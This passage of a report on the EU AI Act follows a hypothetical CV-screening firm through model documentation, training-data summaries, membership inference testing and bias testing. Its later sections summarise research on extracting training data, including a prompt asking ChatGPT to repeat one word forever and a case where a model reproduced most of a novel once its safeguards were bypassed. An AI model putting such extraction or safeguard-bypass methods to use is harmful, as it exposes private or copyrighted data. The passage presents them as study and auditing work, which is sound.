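Article 53(1)(b) entitles providers of AI systems that integrate the model to receive the file. The employer only uses a system, so it has no such right. It receives the software firm's instructions for use and anything else the firm chooses to share. The firm may not be free to share the file, because the Act's confidentiality rules protect the information in it.

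If an employer connects a model to its own applicant database and puts the resulting tool into service under its own name, it becomes the provider of that system as well as its deployer. It can then ask the model provider for the technical documentation. A smaller employer that buys a finished tool has to rely on the software firm to have read that documentation carefully.

### What developers have made available

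Some developers published similar documents before the Act required them. A model card describes a model's architecture, training data, intended uses, performance and known risks. As Teichmann notes, researchers proposed this format in 2019, and Annexes XI and XII resemble it closely. A system card, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-4, describes the risks and safeguards of a model as people will use it. Anyone, including an employer, can read these documents, but the developers choose what to include.

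The documentation that the Act requires for downstream providers is harder to find, because developers tend to supply it on request. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* is a web form through which customers can ask for model documentation. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* is for authorities and downstream providers who have questions about the Model Documentation Form. Both give downstream firms a way to contact the developer, but outsiders cannot compare the files that customers receive.

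The best comparative evidence therefore concerns what companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

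The final average was about 41 out of 100. The table shows eight companies' total scores and the percentage of available points each earned in four areas.

| Company | Total | How it acquired data | Properties of the data | Risks | Release and versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% | 40% | 88% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% | 60% | 88% |
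| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 60% | 75% |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% | 20% | 88% |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 0% | 40% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 60% | 63% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size, languages and subjects, and eight of the 13 earned no points in this category. Twelve published evaluations of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model may score well on questions it has already seen.

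The average was 58 in 2024, but the researchers have since introduced 55 new indicators and left only nine unchanged, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The Index has two limitations for the software firm. It measures public disclosure, so a company with a low score may still send its customers good documentation. It also covers the flagship models of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which predate the Act's documentation duties. Signatories of the Code scored 11 points higher on average than other companies, but Wan and colleagues believe the Code had not yet affected the scores. Mistral had signed the whole Code and was among the three lowest scorers.

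### Should trade secrets limit the file?

Model providers have a commercial reason to keep the documentation they pass downstream short. Choosing and filtering data and designing the training process take a lot of money and experimentation, and a detailed account could help a competitor reproduce the result. A popular model may have thousands of business customers, some of which build competing products, and the provider cannot make the information secret again if one of them leaks it.

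Sending a file to a customer is different from publishing it. Article 53(7) extends the Act's confidentiality rules to information obtained under the article, and the Code's transparency chapter applies them to anyone who receives information from the Form. This protection is probably adequate when the recipient is the AI Office, but it is less reassuring with thousands of recipients, because the provider may never discover which of them leaked the information.

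IBM earned every available point for disclosing how it built its model, and was the only company to name its sources of licensed data. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as those serving both businesses and consumers. They suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks.

IBM may also have had less to lose by disclosing. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total, a small sum for a language model. Wan and colleagues note that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute. This fits the argument that secrecy matters more for frontier models, although Writer disclosed its compute and costs while keeping its model's weights closed.

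Some reasons for secrecy have little to do with competitors. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that publishing the results of risk evaluations could increase their legal liability.

The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for some fields than for others. Exact data mixtures and training methods could be valuable to a competitor. It is harder to see how a competitor could copy a model from a table of its performance on texts by men and women, or from a 200-word description of its provider's bias checks, which downstream providers nevertheless do not receive under the Form. The software firm cannot tell whether a refusal protects a real secret, but the AI Office can ask for the fuller file and judge.

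### The exemption for open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts providers of some open-source models from both files. The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content.

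Teichmann, citing the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, notes that it is unclear how open a model must be to qualify for the open-source exemption. Developers could avoid documenting powerful models if the exemption is too broad, but may be discouraged from releasing models openly if it is too narrow. A licence that forbids commercial use would probably not qualify, because it does not allow use in general.

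A software firm that chooses an exempt model gets the weights but has no right to the technical documentation, so it may learn less about the training data than a customer whose closed model comes with a completed Model Documentation Form. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta published the weights of their flagship models, yet all three scored in the bottom half of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The exemption would matter much less for Apertus, which is fully open.

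### How the file can mislead

Suppose the model provider sends a completed Form with a reassuring entry about data processing: "Filters may be applied to reduce personal information." The entry could mislead the software firm in several ways.

A provider's statement that it "may" filter training data to "reduce" personal information could be too vague. "May" leaves open whether the provider filtered the data for this model, and "reduce" could mean removing 5% of the personal information or 95%. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found similar wording in the training-data summaries that providers must publish. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) cites, for example, a Microsoft statement that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content. These summaries are separate from the documentation passed downstream, but the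 same companies write both.

The entry could also be out of date. Signatories must update the Form when relevant facts change, but they decide which changes are relevant. The Code does not expressly require them to alert everyone who holds an old copy. The Form has a date and a version number, so the software firm can at least check periodically for a newer version.

Third, the entry may be true of a different version of the model. The AI Accountability Lab found that Google had published one summary for a family of models, despite significant differences in how it had trained them. The downstream provider receives a list of the version names that the Form covers, but not the evidence of authenticity. For a downloadable model, this evidence could be a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files change. For a closed model, it could be the web address of the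 service, which would not reveal a change in the weights behind it. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 companies, including Amazon and Mistral, had not published a protocol for naming and retiring versions.

Finally, the entry could be false. The provider might have lied, or its engineers might believe a filter ran on all the data when it ran on only half. The software firm would see the same sentence in either case.

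The Act provides for one check by someone other than the provider. If a provider is based outside the EU, its EU representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation for the authorities and met its other obligations. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end its mandate and inform the AI Office. But this is not independent verification, because the provider chooses the representative and defines its tasks, and the Act does not require the representative to inspect the training data.

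The software firm can recognise vague wording, but it often cannot distinguish an accurate entry from one that is false, outdated or about another version. Its own tests may help it check claims about the model's behaviour. If the model handles German well according to the Form, but the tool misreads German CVs, the claim could be wrong or the fault could lie in the firm's prompt. Claims about how the provider filtered its data are much harder to test this way.

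### Filling in the form for the CV-screening tool

Imagine that the software firm uses a closed model called M4, whose provider has signed the Code. The firm asks for the documentation and receives a Form with these entries, among others:

- **Versions covered:** M4-March and M4-June.
- **Architecture and size:** a transformer, the standard design for language models, with more than one trillion parameters.
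- **Inputs:** text and images, up to 200,000 tokens.
- **Intended uses:** writing, analysis and decision support. The provider prohibits employment decisions without human review.
- **Data sources:** web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data and synthetic data.
- **Data processing:** the provider removed duplicates and advertisements, and filtered out some personal information.

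The firm can use much of this information. The firm confirms that the provider permits the tool as long as a recruiter makes the decision, and it passes that condition on to the employer in the instructions for use. It copies the model's version name and description into its own technical documentation. It also knows that ordinary CVs will fit within the input limit.

The tick beside "user data" is more troubling, because applicants may have pasted their CVs into the provider's chatbot. The Form does not identify which products the data came from. Public documents can be just as unclear. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, compiled by the Index team, notes that Anthropic mentioned data from users who had opted in but did not specify whether this meant only its consumer chatbot.

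The next table compares the Form with the facts that the firm could not establish by testing.

| Hidden fact | What the firm learns from the Form | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the pre-training data | General types and sources | Whether the data included CVs, particular people or the firm's test questions |
| Filtering, and the answers the provider rewarded | A short account of the filtering | How well the filters worked; anything about rewarded answers |
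| Failures the provider found | Nothing specific, as there is no field for test results | Whether the provider tested for hiring bias, and what it found |
| Weights, filters and instructions behind a score | The names of the versions covered | Whether M4-June produced a particular score, and with which hidden instructions |
| Manipulation of the model | Nothing | Whether anyone tampered with the data or weights |
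| Faults other customers reported | Nothing | Whether other recruitment tools have had the same problem |

The firm then also asks the provider whether it tested M4-June for differences between male and female job applicants, whether the user data included CVs, and whether it will warn customers before it changes the model or its filters. The provider should normally answer within 14 days.

The provider replies that an internal test found no significant difference between men and women but declines to share the test CVs. It has removed "most" CVs from its user data. It promises to announce new versions but not changes to its filters.

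The firm can now compare the provider's result with the result from its own 2,000 CVs. If its own test shows that women receive lower scores, it should first look for differences between the two tests, including its own prompt, and then go back to the provider. If neither test finds a difference between men's and women's scores, the firm has somewhat more reason to trust M4-June, although it can examine the evidence only for its own result. It has only the provider's statement that CVs were removed from the user data.

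## Checking what a model was trained on

M4's provider has told the software firm that it removed "most" CVs from its user data. To check this, the firm would need evidence about the training set from outside the provider's private file. It could read the summary of training content that every model provider must publish. It could also test M4, because a model often responds slightly differently to text it was trained on.

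How hard a claim is to check depends on its scope. A good test might confirm that the training set contained a particular CV, but the claim that it contained no CVs covers every CV in existence. Other claims concern the whole collection or its history, such as that the provider has listed all its sources, obtained them lawfully, or covered different groups of people fairly.

### What the public summary must contain

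Article 53(1)(d) requires model providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. They must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. The notice focuses mainly on copyright holders as readers of the summary, but it also mentions companies that build on a model, as the software firm does, and want to judge how diverse its data is.

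| Part of the template | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Size | One of three ranges for each type of content; for text, the highest is "more than 10 trillion tokens" |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and of what type (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
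| Crawled websites | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of content, and the top 10% of domains |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it |
| Other sources | A description, for example of digitised books |
| Processing | How it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. If M4's provider used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, it would have to name only the datasets larger than 300 billion tokens. A public collection of ten million CVs, at a thousand tokens each, comes to 10 billion tokens, so the provider could leave it unnamed and still fill in the template correctly.

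The template requires providers to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled themselves, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies may instead list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If M4's provider crawled 20 million domains, its list would have two million entries. A large job board would probably be on the list, but a jobseeker's personal website would not. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used an unlisted domain.

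A new model's summary is due by the time the model is released. Providers of older models have until August 2027, and they may leave gaps if the information is missing or would take disproportionate effort to recover, but they must justify each gap. If further training makes a summary outdated, the provider must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, demand corrections and impose fines. But according to the notice, it will not check whether a provider used any specific content. The summary is therefore the provider's own public statement, which the Office does not ordinarily compare with the training set.

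The European think tank Open Future had proposed that providers disclose exact dataset sizes and composition, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that the Commission's template accepts broad ranges instead. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* likewise finds that the ranges often group very different models together, although the questions about sources reveal differences between providers.

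### What developers have published

Most large developers published no summary of their training content at first. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released new models without a meaningful summary. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz) found only four documents that their publishers presented as summaries, all from smaller organisations, and a similar file from Microsoft. By 7 August, days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries.

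The count has since risen to 80, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list that includes summaries from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that it believes need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. It also found none for IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2, although IBM came first in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

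The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some entries depend on what counts as being covered by a summary. The list includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists it as part of the Gemini 3 Pro family. The Commission allows one summary for several models only if the content of their summaries would be identical. Otherwise, each later model needs its own account of the additional data. Whether Flash-Lite is missing a summary therefore depends on how Google trained it, which outsiders don't know.

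The summaries for leading models are short, and they are least informative about public datasets and crawled websites. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl and unspecified datasets from the platforms GitHub and HuggingFace, while Google names no datasets.

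Common Crawl's archive consists of separate snapshots, and anyone can look up which pages a snapshot contains, so naming Common Crawl would be more useful if developers also gave the snapshot dates. The AI Accountability Lab points out that most providers do not identify the version they used. Even with a date, a website's owner would learn only that a page was available to the developer, who may have filtered it out before training.

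None of the three developers lists the domains it crawled. OpenAI and Google describe kinds of websites, such as research repositories and government sites. Anthropic does the same and adds that the data includes "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". The template calls for full domain names, such as "example.com".

Other entries leave questions unanswered. OpenAI says its crawled data starts in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, but does not explain where the early material came from. It also says that it did not train on interactions with the model, but did train on interactions with its other services, including ChatGPT. Perhaps OpenAI means that nobody outside the company had used GPT-6 Astra itself before training ended. The ChatGPT data could still include a CV that an applicant once pasted into a chat.

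To grade the summaries, Blankvoort and colleagues split the template into 242 questions, such as whether a provider gives a contact address. They scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and gave more weight to the important questions. The questions about clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produce a transparency score, and those about accessibility and ease of understanding produce a usefulness score. One person scored each summary and a second checked the result, which is a weaker safeguard than two people scoring separately.

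The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* applies this method to 64 summaries. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Transparency on public datasets | Usefulness on crawled websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 90 | 97 | 100 | Not applicable |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 71 | 62 | 51 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 66 | 47 | 46 | 24 |
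| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60 | 53 | 6 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 57 | 48 | 36 | 24 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 57 | 51 | 7 | 39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54 | 58 | 47 | 39 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 53 | 48 | 32 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 43 | 41 | 54 | 0 |

The graders can read the summary but can't access the training data, so a detailed but false summary could earn an A. A summary can also get a high grade because the template requires little information. Bria AI, which makes image models, earned an A for usefulness in the first assessment, but it reported training only on licensed data, and the template requires almost no detail about that kind of data.

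Providers could argue that disclosing their domain lists would help competitors and invite copyright lawsuits, the same grounds they could give for keeping the downstream file short. However, the Commission considered trade secrets when it wrote the template and still included the domain list, while allowing providers to say very little about licensed data. A provider that describes types of website instead of listing domains is reopening a question the Commission has already decided. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

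### How membership inference works

The other source of evidence is the model's behaviour. Membership inference is the attempt to determine from this behaviour whether a particular text was in the model's training set. Researchers usually call it an "attack" because they first studied it as a threat to privacy. As *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) explains, the method relies on models' tendency to be more confident about text they were trained on.

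A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A tester can feed it a CV and record the probability it assigned to each token in the CV. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and it is low when the model predicted the text well. The simplest test flags any text whose loss falls below a certain value as likely training data.

A test that treats low loss as evidence of training can mistake predictable text for text the model has seen. "I am a motivated team player with excellent communication skills" will have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on that exact sentence. Better tests therefore measure whether the loss is lower than the text's predictability would explain. Some compare the model's loss with that of a second model. Others use only the tokens the model found least likely, on the theory that a model will assign very low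 probabilities to a few words in a text it has never seen.

The most principled version is a likelihood ratio. If *s* is the score the model gives to text *x*, the ratio is:

Λ(*x*) = p(*s* | *x* in the training set) / p(*s* | *x* not in the training set)

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2022) describes a test for whether a model was trained on a given text. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and fits a bell curve to the scores from each group. The tester then divides the probability of the tested model's score under the first curve by its probability under the second. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the model was trained on the text.

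Suppose the reference models trained on a certain CV have an average loss of 2.1 on it, and those trained without it average 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. M4's loss on the CV is 2.2, which is half a standard deviation from the first average and one and a half from the second. This loss is therefore about 2.7 times as likely if the CV was in the training set as if it wasn't. That likelihood ratio is weak evidence that M4 was trained on the CV.

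Two rates describe how well a test works. The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. A stricter threshold for flagging lowers both. Researchers often combine the results for all thresholds into one number, the AUC, which is the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

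The AUC can be misleading because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use to make an accusation. Carlini and colleagues argued that researchers should instead report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a position paper, calls for broader benchmarks.

### Why the tests are weak on large models

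*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, which have 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training set, the Pile, is public and comes with a held-out portion, so the researchers could compare texts from the same sources that were and weren't in the training set. In most settings, the attacks were barely better than guessing at telling whether a text was in the training set.

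They offered two explanations. The first is that a large model sees most of its training texts only about once, among billions of others, so each text leaves little trace. The second is that new texts share many phrases with old ones, which blurs the line between texts that were in the training set and texts that were not. For example, almost every sentence in a new CV may already appear in the training set.

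Some earlier results had looked much better, partly because the comparison was unfair. Researchers had used old Wikipedia articles as the texts a model was trained on and articles about recent events as the texts it had not seen, so a test could succeed by detecting the date. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple methods that don't use the model at all could outperform the published attacks on such datasets.

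Duan and colleagues did not train sets of reference models, so a stronger attack might still have worked. Hayes and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) by applying the likelihood-ratio attack to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained their reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions.

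They also found that repeating the training with different random choices could change the verdict on the same text, and that for many texts the verdict was statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. This instability matters more to a jobseeker than the average result does, because the jobseeker wants to know whether the model was trained on one particular CV.

Hayes and colleagues controlled the training of every model in their experiment. The software firm would have to train dozens of models resembling M4 without M4's training data or its developer's budget. Their result therefore shows roughly what a very well-equipped tester can achieve on models far smaller than M4, and the firm would probably do worse.

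Newer studies use models whose developers have published the training data, so researchers can check whether a given text was in it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is a controlled study of one such model, OLMo 2, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark designed to control for confounders, such as differences in date. Both help researchers compare tests, but an error rate measured on OLMo 2 may not hold for a closed model trained on different data.

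### Can a test prove that a text was in the training set?

Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that, to convince a court or a regulator, a tester must show that the test result would be unlikely if the text had not been in the training set. That requires knowing the test's false positive rate for this text and this model. Measuring that rate directly would mean retraining the model many times without the text, which only the developer could do.

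The tester might use other texts as a substitute. Suppose a careers website suspects that M4's training set included its sample CVs. The website writes new CVs and finds that M4 predicts the old ones better. But the new CVs may mention newer software and recent employers, which would be harder for M4 to predict whether or not it was trained on the old CVs. Rewriting the old CVs does not help either, because the rewritten versions may be less natural. The website cannot show that its comparison texts differ from the originals only in whether M4 was trained on them.

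The objection applies to tests on ordinary text chosen after the fact. Other designs avoid the problem to some extent.

**Planted random strings.** If a tester chooses a string at random before publishing it, the tester can calculate the false positive rate. Suppose a provider has told a software firm that it doesn't train on text that customers send through its API. The firm puts a random twelve-digit reference number in a fictional CV and sends the CV through the API many times. When the provider releases its next model, the firm gives it the first six digits and asks for the rest. A model that wasn't trained on the number has a one-in-a-million chance of getting all six right, regardless of how else the provider trained it. With ten attempts, the chance is at most ten in a million.

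If the interface reveals probabilities, the firm can use a more sensitive version of the test. It generates 1,000 numbers, sends only one of them to M4, and later checks how the new model ranks all 1,000. If the new model wasn't trained on the number the firm sent, the chance that this number ranks first is one in 1,000. The firm can use each set only once, because the check sends the other 999 numbers to the provider.

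Planting a made-up string in a text can help show that a model was trained on it, but only if the model remembers the string. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus et al., 2024) describes a test in which such strings were inserted into the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Medium-length strings repeated 100 times were not detectable, but longer ones repeated 1,000 times were, with an AUC of 0.75. *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) reports better results for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, in which random-looking codes were reliably detectable if they occurred at least 90 times in the training data. Developers also routinely remove duplicates, which would delete many of the repetitions. The method cannot help people who have already published their work without planting a string.

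**Dataset inference** tests a whole collection of texts, so that many faint signals can add up. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini and colleagues (2024) combine the scores from several membership tests, then compare the suspect collection with similar texts that its owner never published. On parts of the Pile, the method distinguished training data from held-out data with p-values below 0.1 and no false positives.

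The unpublished texts have to be comparable to the published ones. The careers website would meet this condition if it had written 2,000 sample CVs and published 1,000 of them at random. If it had published the best 1,000, a difference in M4's scores might reflect the quality of the CVs rather than M4's training. Zhang and colleagues consider this condition hard to meet in practice, since an author's unpublished drafts usually differ from the finished work.

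The order of items in a dataset can sometimes also help show whether a model was trained on it. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren and colleagues (2023) study datasets whose items could have been published in any order. If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to random reshufflings, it has probably seen the published file. They detected this in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using test sets of only 1,000 examples. The software firm could use the method to check whether a published fairness test had leaked into M4's training data, if it could obtain the probabilities M4 assigns to the test's text.

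In **verbatim extraction**, the tester gets the model to reproduce a long passage that it is very unlikely to have composed by chance. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It sometimes eventually began to output other text, which the researchers compared with a large collection of web data. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages that matched the web data word for word.

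Extraction has also recovered most of a book. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) tested four closed models on the first Harry Potter novel. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of it almost verbatim without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. With an attempt to bypass safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8%, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

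When a model's output matches a document, a tester can interpret the result without reference models but must rule out other explanations. The service may have retrieved the text from the web, and short or formulaic passages can match by coincidence. Extraction also works better on famous texts, which appear in training sets many times. An ordinary CV that appeared once is much less likely to be extracted, and the provider may block outputs that look like personal data.

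The tests require quite different things from the person running them.

| Test | What the tester needs | Feasible for the software firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | The text, and the model's probability for each of its tokens | Only if the interface reveals probabilities for text the customer supplies, which many closed services do not |
| Likelihood ratio with reference models | Those probabilities, and many similar models trained with and without the text | No |
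| Planted string | A random string planted before training; probabilities or ordinary replies | Yes, for future models |
| Dataset inference | Probabilities, a large collection, and comparable unpublished texts | Rarely |
| Order test | Probabilities, and a dataset in an arbitrary published order | Rarely |
| Verbatim extraction | Ordinary replies, and a copy of the text for comparison | Yes, but it mostly finds text that appears often |

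Some membership tests, including the black-box attack in *Pop Quiz Attack*, need only a model's ordinary replies. This makes closed models easier to test, but anyone using these tests still has to establish their false positive rate.

### Why most alarms can be false

A positive result can be misleading if few of the tested texts were in the training set, even when the test's false positive rate is known and low. Suppose the software firm tests 10,000 CVs, of which ten were in M4's training set. If its test has a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1%, it will flag about two of the ten and about 100 of the other 9,990, so only about 2% of the flagged CVs were in the training set.

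The general formula, where π is the share of tested texts that were in the training set, is:

share of alarms that are correct = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the firm would get about ten false alarms and two correct ones, so 17% of its alarms would be correct. The rate would have to fall to 0.02% for about half of the flagged CVs to be real training texts. A few hundred comparison CVs are too few to verify a rate that low.

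The same test is far more informative when the tester already has strong grounds for suspicion. If half the tested CVs had been in the training set, about 95% of the alarms would be correct. The public summary can help, because a developer that names a dataset or domain gives the tester a reason to suspect particular texts. If the summary is vague, the tester has to search almost at random, and weak tests perform worst under those conditions.

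### What a positive result leaves open

If the software firm gets M4 to reproduce a long, distinctive CV from a small job board with web search switched off, the firm has good evidence that the CV, or a copy of it, was in the training set. This may not contradict the provider's summary. The job board may fall outside the top 10% of domains, or the CV may have come from a public dataset too small for the summary to have to name it. The provider also told the firm only that it had removed "most" CVs from its user data, so some may have remained.

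A positive result is most damaging to a provider that has made a definite denial. If the provider answered "no" about user data in its summary and its new model completes the random reference number the firm planted, the test may have exposed a false answer, which the provider would have to explain. A model that fails to complete the number may have been trained on it without retaining it, so even a thousand tests without a hit would not prove that the provider listed all its sources.

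A tester who finds that a model was trained on a text can't tell from that alone how the provider got it. Two companies could train on the same book, one using a copy it bought and scanned and the other using a copy from a pirate website, and their models might reproduce identical paragraphs. The tester would need purchase records, licences or crawler logs to distinguish the two cases. The same goes for an applicant's CV, which the provider might have taken from a public website or from a chat whose author had opted out of training.

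Representativeness is harder to check, because it depends on proportions. Fifty CVs extracted from M4 would be the ones it memorised best, which are likely to be those that appeared most often on the web, so they would not show what share of the training data concerned women, older workers or people with foreign degrees. To learn that, someone would have to count the training data or a fair sample of it.

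## Testing a closed model through its interface

The software firm can measure what M4 does with a CV even though it can't count what went into M4's training data. This takes only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. If the firm runs 3,000 CVs through its tool and checks every score, it learns how the tool treated those CVs with one version of M4, one prompt and one set of settings. To claim more, it has to argue that other CVs are similar, that the version will stay the same, and that employers will use the tool the same way.

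A test's result can depend as much on the task as on the model. *FAIRE* (2025), a benchmark of racial and gender bias in CV screening, has language models score each CV separately and also rank CVs in batches of five. A tool could do well on one task and badly on the other, because in a batch each CV's position depends on the other four.

### How many CVs are enough?

Suppose the firm counts it as a failure when the tool gives a very low score to an applicant whom recruiters rated as excellent. It tests 3,000 CVs and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − *p*)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

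(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1%. That still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. As a rule of thumb, the bound after *n* clean tests is 3/*n*, so a bound of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean tests.

Above all, the calculation assumes that the test CVs resemble the ones employers will send. If all 3,000 came from recent German graduates, the result would give no bound on the failure rate for nurses who trained in the Philippines. The tests must also be independent. Running 300 CVs ten times each produces 3,000 scores, but the bound on the share of CVs that cause failures is closer to 1%. Finally, the calculation assumes that someone recognises each failure and that the model does not change after the test.

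Small differences between groups take more CVs to detect. Suppose the tool would select 50% of men and 47% of women for interview. The firm wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of CVs it needs in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.47 × 0.53) / (0.50 − 0.47)² ≈ 4,350

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The firm would need about 8,700 CVs in total, from men and women with comparable qualifications. If its existing 2,000 CVs are half from men and half from women, it can reliably detect only gaps of about six percentage points or more.

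It needs fewer if it sends each CV twice and changes only the details that indicate gender. Suppose the tool selects only the man's version in 6% of pairs and only the woman's in 3%. The gap is again three points, but about 780 pairs are enough to detect it, because the two versions have identical qualifications. *HALF* (2025) uses this design with 500 pairs of jobs and candidates. Each CV has a neutral version and six others that begin with a phrase such as "Arab female software engineer". The design measures only the model's reaction to such labels, so it would miss a tool that disadvantages women by marking down career breaks.

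To look for that kind of effect in real CVs, the firm has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and some of that information, such as ethnicity, is sensitive. The Digital Omnibus widened the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Turning the Act into benchmarks

The firm could also use existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to connect such benchmarks to the Act. They started from six ethical principles in the Act's recitals, gathered the articles relevant to each, and translated these into technical requirements. Then they looked for benchmarks that measured each requirement. *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for assessing language models under the Act, counts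 18 technical requirements in COMPL-AI, 12 of which have benchmarks.

COMPL-AI uses two benchmarks for fairness, neither of which involves ranking job applicants. One measures whether a model's judgement of someone's income depends on the person's sex, and the other measures whether the model makes similar recommendations to people with different protected characteristics.

In COMPL-AI, Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 benchmarks on each of 12 models, three of them closed, and converted each result to a score between 0 and 1. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, at 0.84, and two small open models had the lowest, at 0.72. No model scored above 0.68 on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The Act sets no pass mark for these benchmarks, so an average of 0.84 does not mean that a model is 84% compliant. Guldimann and colleagues state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software.

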